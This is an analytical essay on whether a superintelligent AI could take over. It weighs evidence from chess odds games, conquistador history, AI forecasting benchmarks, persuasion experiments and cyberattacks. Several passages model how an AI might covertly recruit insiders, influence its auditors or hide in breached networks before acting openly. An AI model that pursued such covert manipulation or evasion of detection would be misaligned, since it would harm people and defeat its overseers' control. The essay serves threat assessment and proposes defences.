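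Programs have since become much better at playing with fewer pieces. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess program, have made versions of it specially for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports that one of these versions played 18 games without one of its knights against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, with 15 minutes a side plus ten seconds a move. It won 14, drew two and lost two, scoring 83% of the points. The best earlier result against grandmasters with the same handicap was Komodo Dragon's 33%, from three wins, eight draws and ten losses over three matches.

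Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players alive, then tried several handicaps.

| Opponent and handicap | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nakamura, given a knight | Blitz | 1 win, 2 draws, 13 losses |
| Nakamura, given a rook | Blitz | 2 wins, 5 draws, 7 losses |
| Nakamura, given a queen | Bullet (faster than blitz) | Match drawn |
| Lenderman, given a knight | Rapid | 2 wins, 2 draws, 14 losses |

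According to Chessdom's *Hikaru Nakamura vs Leela*, Nakamura, playing with an extra knight, scored 12.5% against the chess engine, far better than the 4% that other players in the world's top 50 had scored in 80 games without a win. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura expected an extra rook to make more difference than it did.

Chess gives a rough measure of how much material makes up for a gap in skill. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) counts a knight as 3 points of material and a queen as 9, and estimates that each point Leela gives up is worth about 70 Elo rating points to the person playing against it. By the Elo formula, each extra point multiplies the ratio of the person's expected score to Leela's by about 1.5, so taking away Leela's queen instead of a knight multiplies it by about 11.

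Skill can make up for missing pieces in chess, and programs can keep getting better at this, but only up to a point. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) says that by late 2025 a person needed to be close to international master strength, one level below grandmaster, to break even in blitz against the chess program Leela playing without its queen. For a prize offered in March 2026, the developers removed both of Leela's knights, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela odds challenges on Lichess* (2026) predicted that only a player at about world-elite level would win it. The developers did not offer games in which Leela had to play without most of its pieces.

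These handicaps are also tiny compared with the one an AI would face. If a pawn counts as one point, a full set of pieces, excluding the king, is worth about 39 points. A side without its queen still has 30, so its opponent has only 1.3 times as much material.

People do better when they have time to think. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading Leela 4 to 3 with one game left in a knight-odds match at slow, classical speed, according to a message that Blass (2025) quotes in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Leela Chess Zero also suggests that the gap between people's slow and fast play is wider than usual when the program gives odds. This fits Grace's view that an AI's advantage would be greatest in rapid exchanges.

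Some differences between chess and the real world favour a superintelligent AI, and others favour humanity. In chess, the rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and neither can bring in allies or win over the other's pieces. A real strategist has more ways to use intelligence, including recruitment, which is so valuable in Lanchester's equations. But Leela learned from enormous numbers of practice games, while nobody can practise conquering the Earth. Humans might also be able to change the rules when they are losing, or turn the AI off, which Leela's opponents can't do.

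### Clever people and powerful people

If greater intelligence brought much greater power, very intelligent people should be very powerful. Grace finds little sign that they are. She cites rough estimates that somebody with an IQ of 130, higher than about 98% of people, can expect to earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than somebody of average IQ. Elected representatives are only somewhat cleverer than average, and Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, is not a major force in the world. She also notes that many people who become hugely successful through mental ability, such as comedians and songwriters, do so by displaying it to an audience rather than by using it to make decisions.

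Barak and Edelman cite better data, which Dal Bó and colleagues took from the entrance tests that Swedish men sat for the army.

| Occupation | Test score, in standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10 to 24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 25 to 249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
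| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

On cognitive tests, the average chief executive of a large Swedish company scored higher than about 80% of men, and the average doctor higher than about 88%, but the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick processing of information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1% on such tests, about three standard deviations above average. They consider it possible that companies choose badly and would do better with cleverer bosses, but unlikely given how much companies pay the bosses they choose.

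The table also contains some evidence against their view, since chief executives' scores rise steadily with the size of their company. Ability appears to be one of several things that help. The data show little about power taken without consent, however, because they concern power that other people grant through votes, appointments and investment. Voters, for example, may prefer somebody they trust to somebody brilliant.

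Grace uses chess again to argue that the range of human ability is fairly wide. She is answering the common objection that all people have similar brains, so comparing them can't show what a much larger difference in intelligence would do. The best and worst human players are about 2,000 Elo points apart, while by her rough figures an amateur is between 400 and 2,800 points above a player who moves at random. Computers reached amateur standard in the 1950s but didn't beat the world champion until 1997. If the human range were narrow, they should have crossed it faster.

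Her answer works for chess skill, but chess skill comes largely from years of practice, and an untrained genius would lose to a dull club player. Her answer also compares the human range only with what lies below it. The range could be wide by that measure and still be small compared with what is possible above it. Data about people can't rule that out, since they cover only the human range. But they are evidence against the claim that everyday life already shows intelligence overwhelming every other advantage.

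### Small armies that conquered empires

A few historical cases look more favourable to a small, capable force. Hernán Cortés set out for Mexico in 1519 with six hundred men, sixteen horses and ten cannon, according to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, and two years later he took the Aztec capital. In Peru, Francisco Pizarro's few hundred men captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa while some forty thousand of his soldiers were nearby. The Spaniards collected a huge ransom for him but still executed him. Around the same time, Afonso de Albuquerque seized several important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with only about a thousand European soldiers.

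In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, treats the three men's conquests as precedents for an AI takeover. He argues that modest advantages in technology, experience and cunning let their tiny forces defeat far larger societies that they knew very little about. By his account, one entity could therefore take over the world without first becoming stronger than everyone else combined. He adds that he is not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail.

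The Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of local allies. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists divisions inside both empires among historians' explanations, along with boldness, firepower and horses. Pizarro arrived during a civil war and made alliances with local peoples on the way to Cuzco, the Inca capital. Most of the soldiers on Cortés's side were local people who wanted the Aztecs gone. In Lanchester's terms, the conquistadors added to their numbers through alliances rather than overcoming a numerical disadvantage. According to Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, Cortés later asserted Spanish authority over the groups that had fought beside him.

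Disease also helped the Spaniards. According to the same account, smallpox killed thousands in the Aztec capital and helped Cortés take the city as much as weapons and strategy did. In Peru, an epidemic had already killed an emperor and his heir, which set off the civil war. Kokotajlo replies that even if disease had destroyed 90% of these empires' strength, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards, and that disease did not help Afonso. But a society that loses 90% of its people probably loses more than 90% of its strength, because it loses commanders and farmers as well as soldiers. By the square law alone, its fighting power would fall by 99%.

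These cases were also chosen from successes. Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, with the same weapons and similar aims, and four survived. Europeans failed to conquer most of Africa's interior until the late nineteenth century, when malaria medicines had improved. Afonso captured ports, which ships could supply and defend, but not the countries behind them.

Still, the conquests suggest that an enormous lead in numbers is not enough by itself. Two large, organized states fell to invaders they could have defeated in the first week, because they did not understand the threat in time and because many of their neighbours and subjects preferred the invaders. An AI might find similar divisions today. But the conquistadors also had bodies, swords and a homeland across the sea that the Aztecs could not reach.

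### Forecasting as a test of planning

Anybody planning a takeover would have to predict what people will do. In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think chance leaves little room for improvement. If they are right, the unpredictability that Barak and Edelman rely on would limit a superintelligence almost as much as it limits people.

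The gap between AI systems and the best human forecasters has closed quickly. ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of prediction. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The institute's earlier update, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, reported that superforecasters led by 0.017 points, about a year of AI progress, and projected that AI systems would match them around November 2026.

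In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system did best, followed closely by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. It was also the first AI to rank above the median superforecast on questions from prediction markets. Those questions often concern one-off events, so they test judgment more than questions about published statistics do.

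Good Judgment, which has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasters' predictions, called this comparison unfair. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from individuals working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams and when they update their views. The company also suspects that the systems rely on market prices. Forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

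In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) tested that suspicion on 527 ForecastBench entrants. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 scored worse than the market price they had been given, and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. Either there is little room to improve on a good market price for such questions, or nobody has found out how to do it yet.

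The most useful comparison, because it has fresh human forecasts, is a contest at the forecasting site Metaculus between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck, compared with 20 in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. A team of all 274 bots lost by 12 points, so adding more AIs made the team worse.

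Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who now works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says it is now close. He still finds AI's judgment generally worse than people's, but he now thinks judgment matters less than he once believed, because an AI can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. One system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to answer a single question.

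Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has therefore held so far, but only narrowly, since AI systems have caught up with the best forecasters without clearly passing them. If AI systems stay at that level, that will be good evidence of a ceiling. A few months of near-equality is not good evidence of one, because an AI that was going to far surpass the best forecasters would also have to match them first.

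Planning also requires conditional forecasts, which predict what would happen if the planner took a particular action. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought they were still behind top superforecasters. A takeover might also take years, whereas the ForecastBench questions that have resolved lean towards the shortest time spans, as Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes.

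AI progress has been especially hard to predict. Alexander writes that the top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. He cites their estimate in summer 2026 that AI had only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. An AI making long plans would need to make the same kind of prediction about rival AIs.

### Results that would settle it

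The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should fix the problem of old human forecasts. A decisive test would also compare AI systems with teams of superforecasters who have good AI tools, using conditional questions that take a year or more to resolve and hiding market prices from both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about the ceiling if each new generation of AI beat those teams by a wider margin. They would be right, at least for forecasting, if AI matched the teams but got no further ahead for several generations while still improving at mathematics and programming.

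Measuring the rate at which ability replaces resources would take a different experiment. The Institute already uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game and change one thing. Researchers could use a similar game, with alliances and hidden information, to find the smallest share of land and armies with which an AI wins half its games against people who have AI advisers. The important result would be how that share changes as models improve. If it levelled off at a tenth, for example, a much cleverer system would still need a tenth of the world's land and armies to have an even chance of winning. If it kept shrinking towards zero, humanity's numbers would look like a much weaker defence.

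## Whether an AI could persuade enough people

In Lanchester's equations, an outnumbered side gains a great deal when opponents switch to its side. An AI without a body would have to get people to switch mainly by communicating with them, which is why Bostrom includes social manipulation among the superpowers a superintelligence might have. How hard this would be depends on which people the AI needs and what it needs them to do.

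An AI would have to influence millions of people slightly to win an election for a friendly candidate or to make people comfortable with its growing power. The plan might still work if most of the people it tried to persuade ignored it. Getting past the guards at a data centre, or stopping an order from reaching an army, would require particular people to do something serious, and one person who refused and reported it could ruin the attempt. A plan that took months would also need helpers who stayed loyal while friends, employers and the news gave them reasons to stop.

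Nearly all the experiments measure small shifts among ordinary people. Typically, a paid participant messages a chatbot for about ten minutes and rates their agreement with a political opinion before and after. Researchers can't ethically try to turn a security officer against a real employer, so the evidence about people in key posts is indirect.

### What one conversation can do

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 76,977 responses from British adults. In conversations averaging nine minutes, one of 19 models argued for a position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that no model had tried to persuade. The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinion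 by 11.8 points. Conversations were 40 to 50% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model.

The researchers also estimated that a model combining every persuasive feature they had tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at the start.

Models were most persuasive when they made many factual claims, but their claims became less reliable as they made more of them. When the researchers told GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. Lying doesn't seem to have made it more persuasive, though. When the researchers told another model to invent evidence, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive.

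In this experiment, personal data added less than half a point on average, though people often worry that an AI could use such data to work out exactly what would move each individual. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) had seemed to show a larger effect. In that study, 900 people had short online debates with either GPT-4 or another person. When GPT-4 was given its opponent's age, politics and a few other facts, it was the more persuasive debater 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. Without those facts, its results were statistically indistinguishable from a person's.

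In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues corrected a calculation in their experiment (*Author Correction*, 2026). After the correction, GPT-4 with personal data did not do significantly better than GPT-4 without it, so the experiment can't show that the data made the difference. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The fear that personal data would make an AI more persuasive therefore has little support so far, but these experiments gave the models only a handful of facts, much less than an AI would know after reading years of somebody's private messages.

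Lin and colleagues tested whether chatbots could persuade voters before three national elections (*Nature*, December 2025). According to Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of traditional advertisements in earlier campaigns. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points. Chatbots moved opposition voters by about ten points among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles. All the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

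A ten-point shift could come from everybody moving a little, so it doesn't show how many people changed sides. David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said in an interview in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that roughly one in ten Canadians and Poles switched the candidate they said they would vote for, as did about one in 25 Americans. He added that these figures measure intentions rather than actual votes.

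Persuading fewer people than that would change the result of many elections. But rival campaigns would have chatbots too, and in these experiments the chatbots shifted people's views in both directions. A single AI would gain most if it had no competition, or if the competing campaigns all relied on copies of it.

### Comparing AI with skilled persuaders

How persuasive an AI is compared with humans matters more than the absolute size of its effect, because people have always had to cope with human persuaders. An AI that only matched them would fall far short of Bostrom's standard for a superpower. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent difference in persuasiveness between people and language models, but the experiments it pooled used older systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.

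Newer models have been more persuasive than human experts in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested them against increasingly skilled human persuaders in conversations with 6,923 people. The persuaders included laypeople, debaters and canvassers. The best laypeople came from a tournament with 1,154 entrants. The debaters included four world champions, who helped to choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The median canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations for their employer's causes.

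| Human persuaders | Opinion moved (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament's best laypeople | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching had debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and showed them what it would have written in their place, but they still lost. None of the researchers' 318 estimates for individual people was above the AI's average.

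The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly a debater's length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. So in late 2025 and early 2026, a chatbot was about as persuasive per word as some of the world's best debaters, and it won because it could write more.

There is clearly room to be more persuasive than the best humans, but readers' attention limits how much an AI can gain by writing more. At full speed the AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, compared with 12 when the researchers slowed it down, and the extra claims were associated with a gain of about four points. If each further tripling of claims added another four points, the next gain would require more than a hundred claims. Six replies of 294 words are already as long as a magazine article,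 and few people would read three times as much from a stranger. A superintelligence might do better by finding stronger arguments, but nobody has measured how much more persuasive that could make it.

The experiment also tested only written persuasion between strangers. Salespeople, negotiators and politicians might have done better than the debaters and canvassers, and almost anyone might do better at persuading a friend.

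### Getting people to act

Someone who agrees with an AI is of little use to it until they act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, therefore asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with an AI about the petition raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with one about a neutral topic.

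The extra signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause but hadn't yet acted, so the result doesn't mean that the AI converted 20 opponents. Signing was free and took a minute or two, and the researchers paid people to take part. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether an AI could get somebody to break the law or risk a job.

The researchers also found no correlation between changing opinions and getting signatures. Of the eight approaches they compared, the one that changed people's views most produced the fewest signatures. This weakens much of the other evidence, because most experiments on AI persuasion measure only what people say they think. It also suggests that an AI would gain more supporters by finding people who already want what it offers than by arguing with those who don't.

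Donation experiments test whether AI can persuade people to give up a small amount of money. In their last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them give any part of it to Save the Children. The AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) also found that language models wrote more effective donation appeals than people did.

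In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They criticized the usual tests because participants either lose nothing by being persuaded or are asked to give to charity, and many people happily give to charities such as Save the Children anyway.

The best evidence against their prediction comes from a quiz experiment in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Quiz takers were paid for correct answers, and other people were paid to talk them into particular answers, some of them wrong. Quiz takers got 70% right on their own, 62% when a person argued for the wrong answers, and 55% when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

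The quiz takers didn't know they were acting against their own interest, and the same is true of most fraud victims. Americans reported losing more than $12 billion to fraud in 2024, according to the Federal Trade Commission, so ordinary human skill is often enough to get people to harm themselves. An AI would find it much harder to persuade someone who understood what they were giving up. The quiz result weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction but doesn't refute it, because the human persuaders had no special training.

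### How long the effects last

Most of the change in opinion fades. In the 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. Rand told AFP that about a third of the voter study's effect on Americans lasted that long.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with the people who had talked with debaters, canvassers and AI, in most cases about ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically undetectable 0.4. For donations, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable after four and a half months.

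If 60% of the remaining change in opinion faded every month, almost nothing would be left after ten months. But 1.9 points did remain, so a small part of the change seems to last, although the comparison is rough because it combines different experiments. A shift of two points would matter in a close election, but it wouldn't be enough to keep an accomplice loyal.

An AI could talk to the same people repeatedly. Nobody knows whether the effects of these conversations would accumulate, and the little evidence available suggests they would not. In the quiz, Claude began about 13 percentage points ahead of the human persuaders and lost about one point of that lead with each question. After quiz takers had confidently rejected one of its wrong answers, they followed its advice on 61% of questions, down from 73%. Human persuaders did not lose influence in the same situation. Liu and colleagues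 suggest that people learned to discount the AI's advice after seeing it argue for something false.

Some people now talk to chatbots for months, however, which is much longer than an exchange of ten questions. In a study published in 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed nearly a thousand people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day reported more loneliness and more emotional dependence on it. The cause is unclear, because heavy use may make people lonelier and lonely people may also use chatbots more. Later that year, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it.

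In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. As far as anyone knows, the model did nothing to organize the protests, so an AI trying to recruit defenders might find some easily. But OpenAI withdrew the model again in February 2026 despite protests. Attachment to an AI can make switching it off unpopular, but that is far from enough to prevent it.

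### Bones, friends and gullibility

Barak and Edelman are sceptical of social manipulation as a superpower, because more intelligence soon stops helping when the listener wants to keep what it has. A person is far cleverer than a dog or a child, they point out, yet may be unable to talk the dog out of a bone or the child out of a toy.

Dogs can't follow an argument, so the example leaves out the main thing people use to persuade each other. A person can also offer the dog a better bone. Still, there is evidence of diminishing returns when AI models try to persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models trained with ten times as much compute moved opinion by about 1.6 points more. At that rate, gaining another ten points would take about two million times the compute. *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* reports the same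 pattern for single messages.

An AI can also become more persuasive without getting larger. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size, but were trained differently after the initial stage, differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute. Barak and Edelman are probably right that raw intelligence helps less with persuasion than with chess, but a system that learned from billions of conversations might become more persuasive for other reasons.

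Timothy Lee, who writes Understanding AI, thinks people who expect superhuman persuasion misunderstand how it works. In a reply to readers, he says people are most easily persuaded by those they trust and feel connected to, and more easily face to face than by phone or in writing. An AI "starts off with no friends" and can't meet anyone in person. Lee also expects organizations to notice if a stranger asks several of their staff oddly specific questions.

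His point about friends is less convincing now. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, and listeners in their donation experiment rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers. They also cite research that found video only slightly more persuasive than text. Seeing someone on a video call is also no longer reliable proof that the person is real. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues.

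Lee's argument is stronger where trust depends on years of shared work. The employee at Arup believed the people on the call were colleagues, so the criminals exploited trust that real colleagues had earned. Organizations can protect that kind of trust by checking identities and, as Lee expects, comparing notes.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist, argues more generally in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday* that people are much harder to fool than most of us suppose. He reasons that our ancestors would have stopped listening to others if it had usually harmed them, so people evolved to check claims against what they already know and to consider who is making them. Mercier thinks propaganda and election campaigns mostly fail to change minds. Many people repeat wild rumours, but very few act on them.

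Some of the experiments fit this. Americans, who had heard about Trump and Harris for months, shifted their views much less than Canadians and Poles did. GPT-4's advantage with personal data was not statistically significant on the topics where people had the strongest opinions. In the quiz, people followed Claude's advice 89% of the time when it was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong, so they often rejected bad advice.

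Listeners were much worse at spotting individual falsehoods. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the persuaders' claims and found almost no correlation (0.05) between the results and how much listeners thought their partner had lied or made things up. False claims were also associated with about as much persuasion as true ones.

Vigilance seems to work when people know something about the subject or catch a source in a mistake. It works poorly against a stream of plausible claims that nobody has time to check. A superintelligence would presumably make fewer mistakes for people to catch. But Mercier's distinction between believing and acting still matters, because a takeover would require people to act on what they had heard, often to their own disadvantage.

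The most common practical objection is that people won't listen for long enough. Volunteers talked to these chatbots because researchers paid them to. If each of the 7 million digital workers that Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025 held one 14-minute conversation at a time, together they could talk to every adult in Britain in about two hours, but most of those adults wouldn't want to take part. An AI that people already consulted about their work, health and politics would avoid this problem because it would have their attention before it tried to persuade them.

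### A few people in the right posts

People in positions of trust sometimes betray that trust. Aldrich Ames, an officer of the US Central Intelligence Agency, spied for Moscow for nine years and received more than $2 million. He had volunteered because he needed money. An AI with money might attract someone like Ames without being unusually persuasive, but it couldn't choose who that would be. This limit matters more if the AI needs specific people, such as the three who control a particular system, because it has to succeed with all of them. If any hundred helpers would do, it can look for them among billions of people.

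Yudkowsky has reported five typed role-plays in which he played an AI trying to persuade a volunteer to release it. He won three, but he has never published the transcripts.

Some simple arithmetic shows why secret recruitment differs from an election campaign. Suppose that each person an AI approaches agrees with probability *s*, and that anyone who refuses reports it with probability *r*. The chance that it gets an agreement before anybody reports it is

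*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*r*).

If an AI asks people for help one at a time, and 10% agree while a fifth of the others report it, it has a 36% chance of recruiting an accomplice before anyone reports it. Its chance of recruiting three is about 5%. These calculations use invented rates and assume that people decide independently and that somebody acts on the first report.

| Chance that a person agrees | A fifth of refusers report it | Half of refusers report it |
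|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 17% | 4% |

Persuasive skill matters more here than in an election, since an AI that doubled its success rate with each person would more than triple its chance of recruiting all three. Reporting matters just as much. If half of those who refused reported the approach, the more persuasive AI would do slightly worse than the less persuasive one did when only a fifth reported it. Companies and governments can influence how often staff report these approaches, for example by making reporting easy and never punishing a false alarm.

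The table understates the AI's difficulty in one way, because it ignores the chance that accomplices change their minds later. It may also overstate the difficulty, because people might help without realizing there was anything to refuse or report, as when an employee follows a chatbot's ordinary-looking advice.

### What AI companies check for

The leading AI companies disagree about whether to treat persuasion as a severe risk. In 2023 OpenAI made persuasion one of the four risks it tracked under the first version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on the most serious dangers from its models. It dropped persuasion in April 2025, and said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would deal with it through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

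Shyam Krishna of the research organization RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a broader issue for society and regulators. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the company is considering only mundane and reversible harms, and that the danger may not stay limited to those.

Google moved in the opposite direction in September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its own framework. It set a "critical capability level", a threshold at which a model could do severe harm unless the company took precautions. The definition quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" where the stakes are high. Manipulation is still one of three kinds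 of misuse in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), alongside cyber attacks and weapons of mass destruction. The company assesses new frontier models against these thresholds before their first public release.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. It sets out three tiers of danger for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, and it favours monitoring models after release over testing them beforehand. Both companies call their approach exploratory. Google DeepMind (2026) does so in reporting its experiments on how often models try to manipulate people and how well they succeed. The remaining disagreement is therefore largely about whether to check for manipulation before or after a model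 is released.

Monitoring after release makes sense for propaganda campaigns, because those depend on what users do with a model. Such monitoring would come too late if a model manipulated the people who decide whether to release it. Hackenburg and colleagues mention that an AI with the wrong goals might influence the humans who audit it. These auditors are a small group in key posts who talk to the model for longer than almost anyone.

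Companies could learn more from exercises with staff of that kind. Many firms already hire people to test whether employees will let a stranger past security, and the employees know such tests happen. An AI company could run similar tests for a year, with its own models trying to persuade staff to do something harmless. Staff could receive real rewards for reporting an attempt and real penalties for giving in. The company could also compare each new model with the best human testers and give the staff an AI adviser from another company.

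If the newest models did no better than the human testers, and several generations passed without improvement, it would be hard to argue that an AI could reliably persuade the people it needed. The sceptics' view would be hard to defend if the success rate kept rising even though the staff had warnings, advisers and good reasons to refuse. To measure effects on public opinion, researchers still need to have rival AIs talk to the same people for months and record what those people do, as well as what they say they believe.

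## Whether an AI could hack enough of what matters

An AI that couldn't talk people into helping it might still break into the computers they rely on. The fourth premise of the argument set out earlier is that an AI could breach enough of the computers that direct humanity's workers, weapons, factories and chips. Criminals of ordinary ability break into computers every day, and AI models now do so too, so the disagreement, as with persuasion, is about how many computers an AI would need to breach, and which ones.

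To take over, an AI would have to breach many networks, because no single network runs a country. It would have to keep its access long enough to use it, and go unnoticed until people could no longer respond. It would also have to get into the systems that matter, which are not always the badly protected ones.

Past events have met some of these conditions, but not all of them at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, including many at airlines and hospitals. The accident showed how far one failure can spread when many organizations depend on the same supplier. But everybody noticed within hours, and most of the machines were working again within about a week. In February 2024 US agencies said that Chinese state hackers had kept access to some American critical infrastructure for at least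 five years. That access was secret and well targeted, but it covered a limited number of organizations, and as far as anyone knows the hackers never used it to disrupt anything.

### From a flaw to an effect

Finding a vulnerability is only the first step in an attack, and most vulnerabilities are of little use. To exploit one, the attacker has to use it to do something useful on somebody else's machine, where other protections may get in the way. The attacker then has to keep access while the owners update their software, replace equipment and look for intruders. Even after months inside, the attacker may not know the organization well enough to get a particular result from it.

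An attack can overcome all of these obstacles and still achieve little. In December 2015, hackers who had spent months inside the networks of Ukrainian electricity companies cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Engineers restored it within about six hours by going out and operating the equipment by hand.

AI companies can train models to clear the first two hurdles, finding flaws and exploiting them, much more easily than the others. A computer can check at once whether a flaw is real and whether an exploit worked, so a model can practise millions of times. It takes much longer to find out whether an intruder would still be undetected a year later, or whether a change to a company's systems would have the intended effect on the company. Strong results in finding and exploiting flaws are therefore weaker evidence that a model could clear the later hurdles.

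Staying hidden gets harder as the number of breached networks grows. Suppose that the defenders of each network have a probability *q* of noticing the intruder in any given month. The chance that nobody notices in *n* networks over *m* months is

(1 − *q*)^(*nm*).

If *q*, the monthly risk of detection in each network, is 1%, an AI would have a 55% chance of hiding in ten networks for six months and a 0.2% chance of hiding in a hundred networks. To have an even chance of hiding in a thousand networks for that long, it would have to reduce *q* to about 1 in 8,700.

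The assumptions behind these figures, that discoveries are independent and that a single one would ruin the plan, are not quite right. Defenders who found one intrusion might take it for ordinary crime and not connect it with the others. But once they understood what they had found, they could tell everybody else what to look for. The security firm Mandiant found that the intrusions it investigated in 2024 went undetected for a median of 11 days, but that figure includes extortionists who announced themselves and leaves out intruders nobody caught.

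An AI could avoid much of this risk by quietly breaching a few networks and leaving the rest until the last moment, as in Bostrom's sequence of covert preparation followed by open action. It would then need to breach the remaining networks extremely quickly, and a large number of those attacks would have to work on the first try.

### Results on test networks

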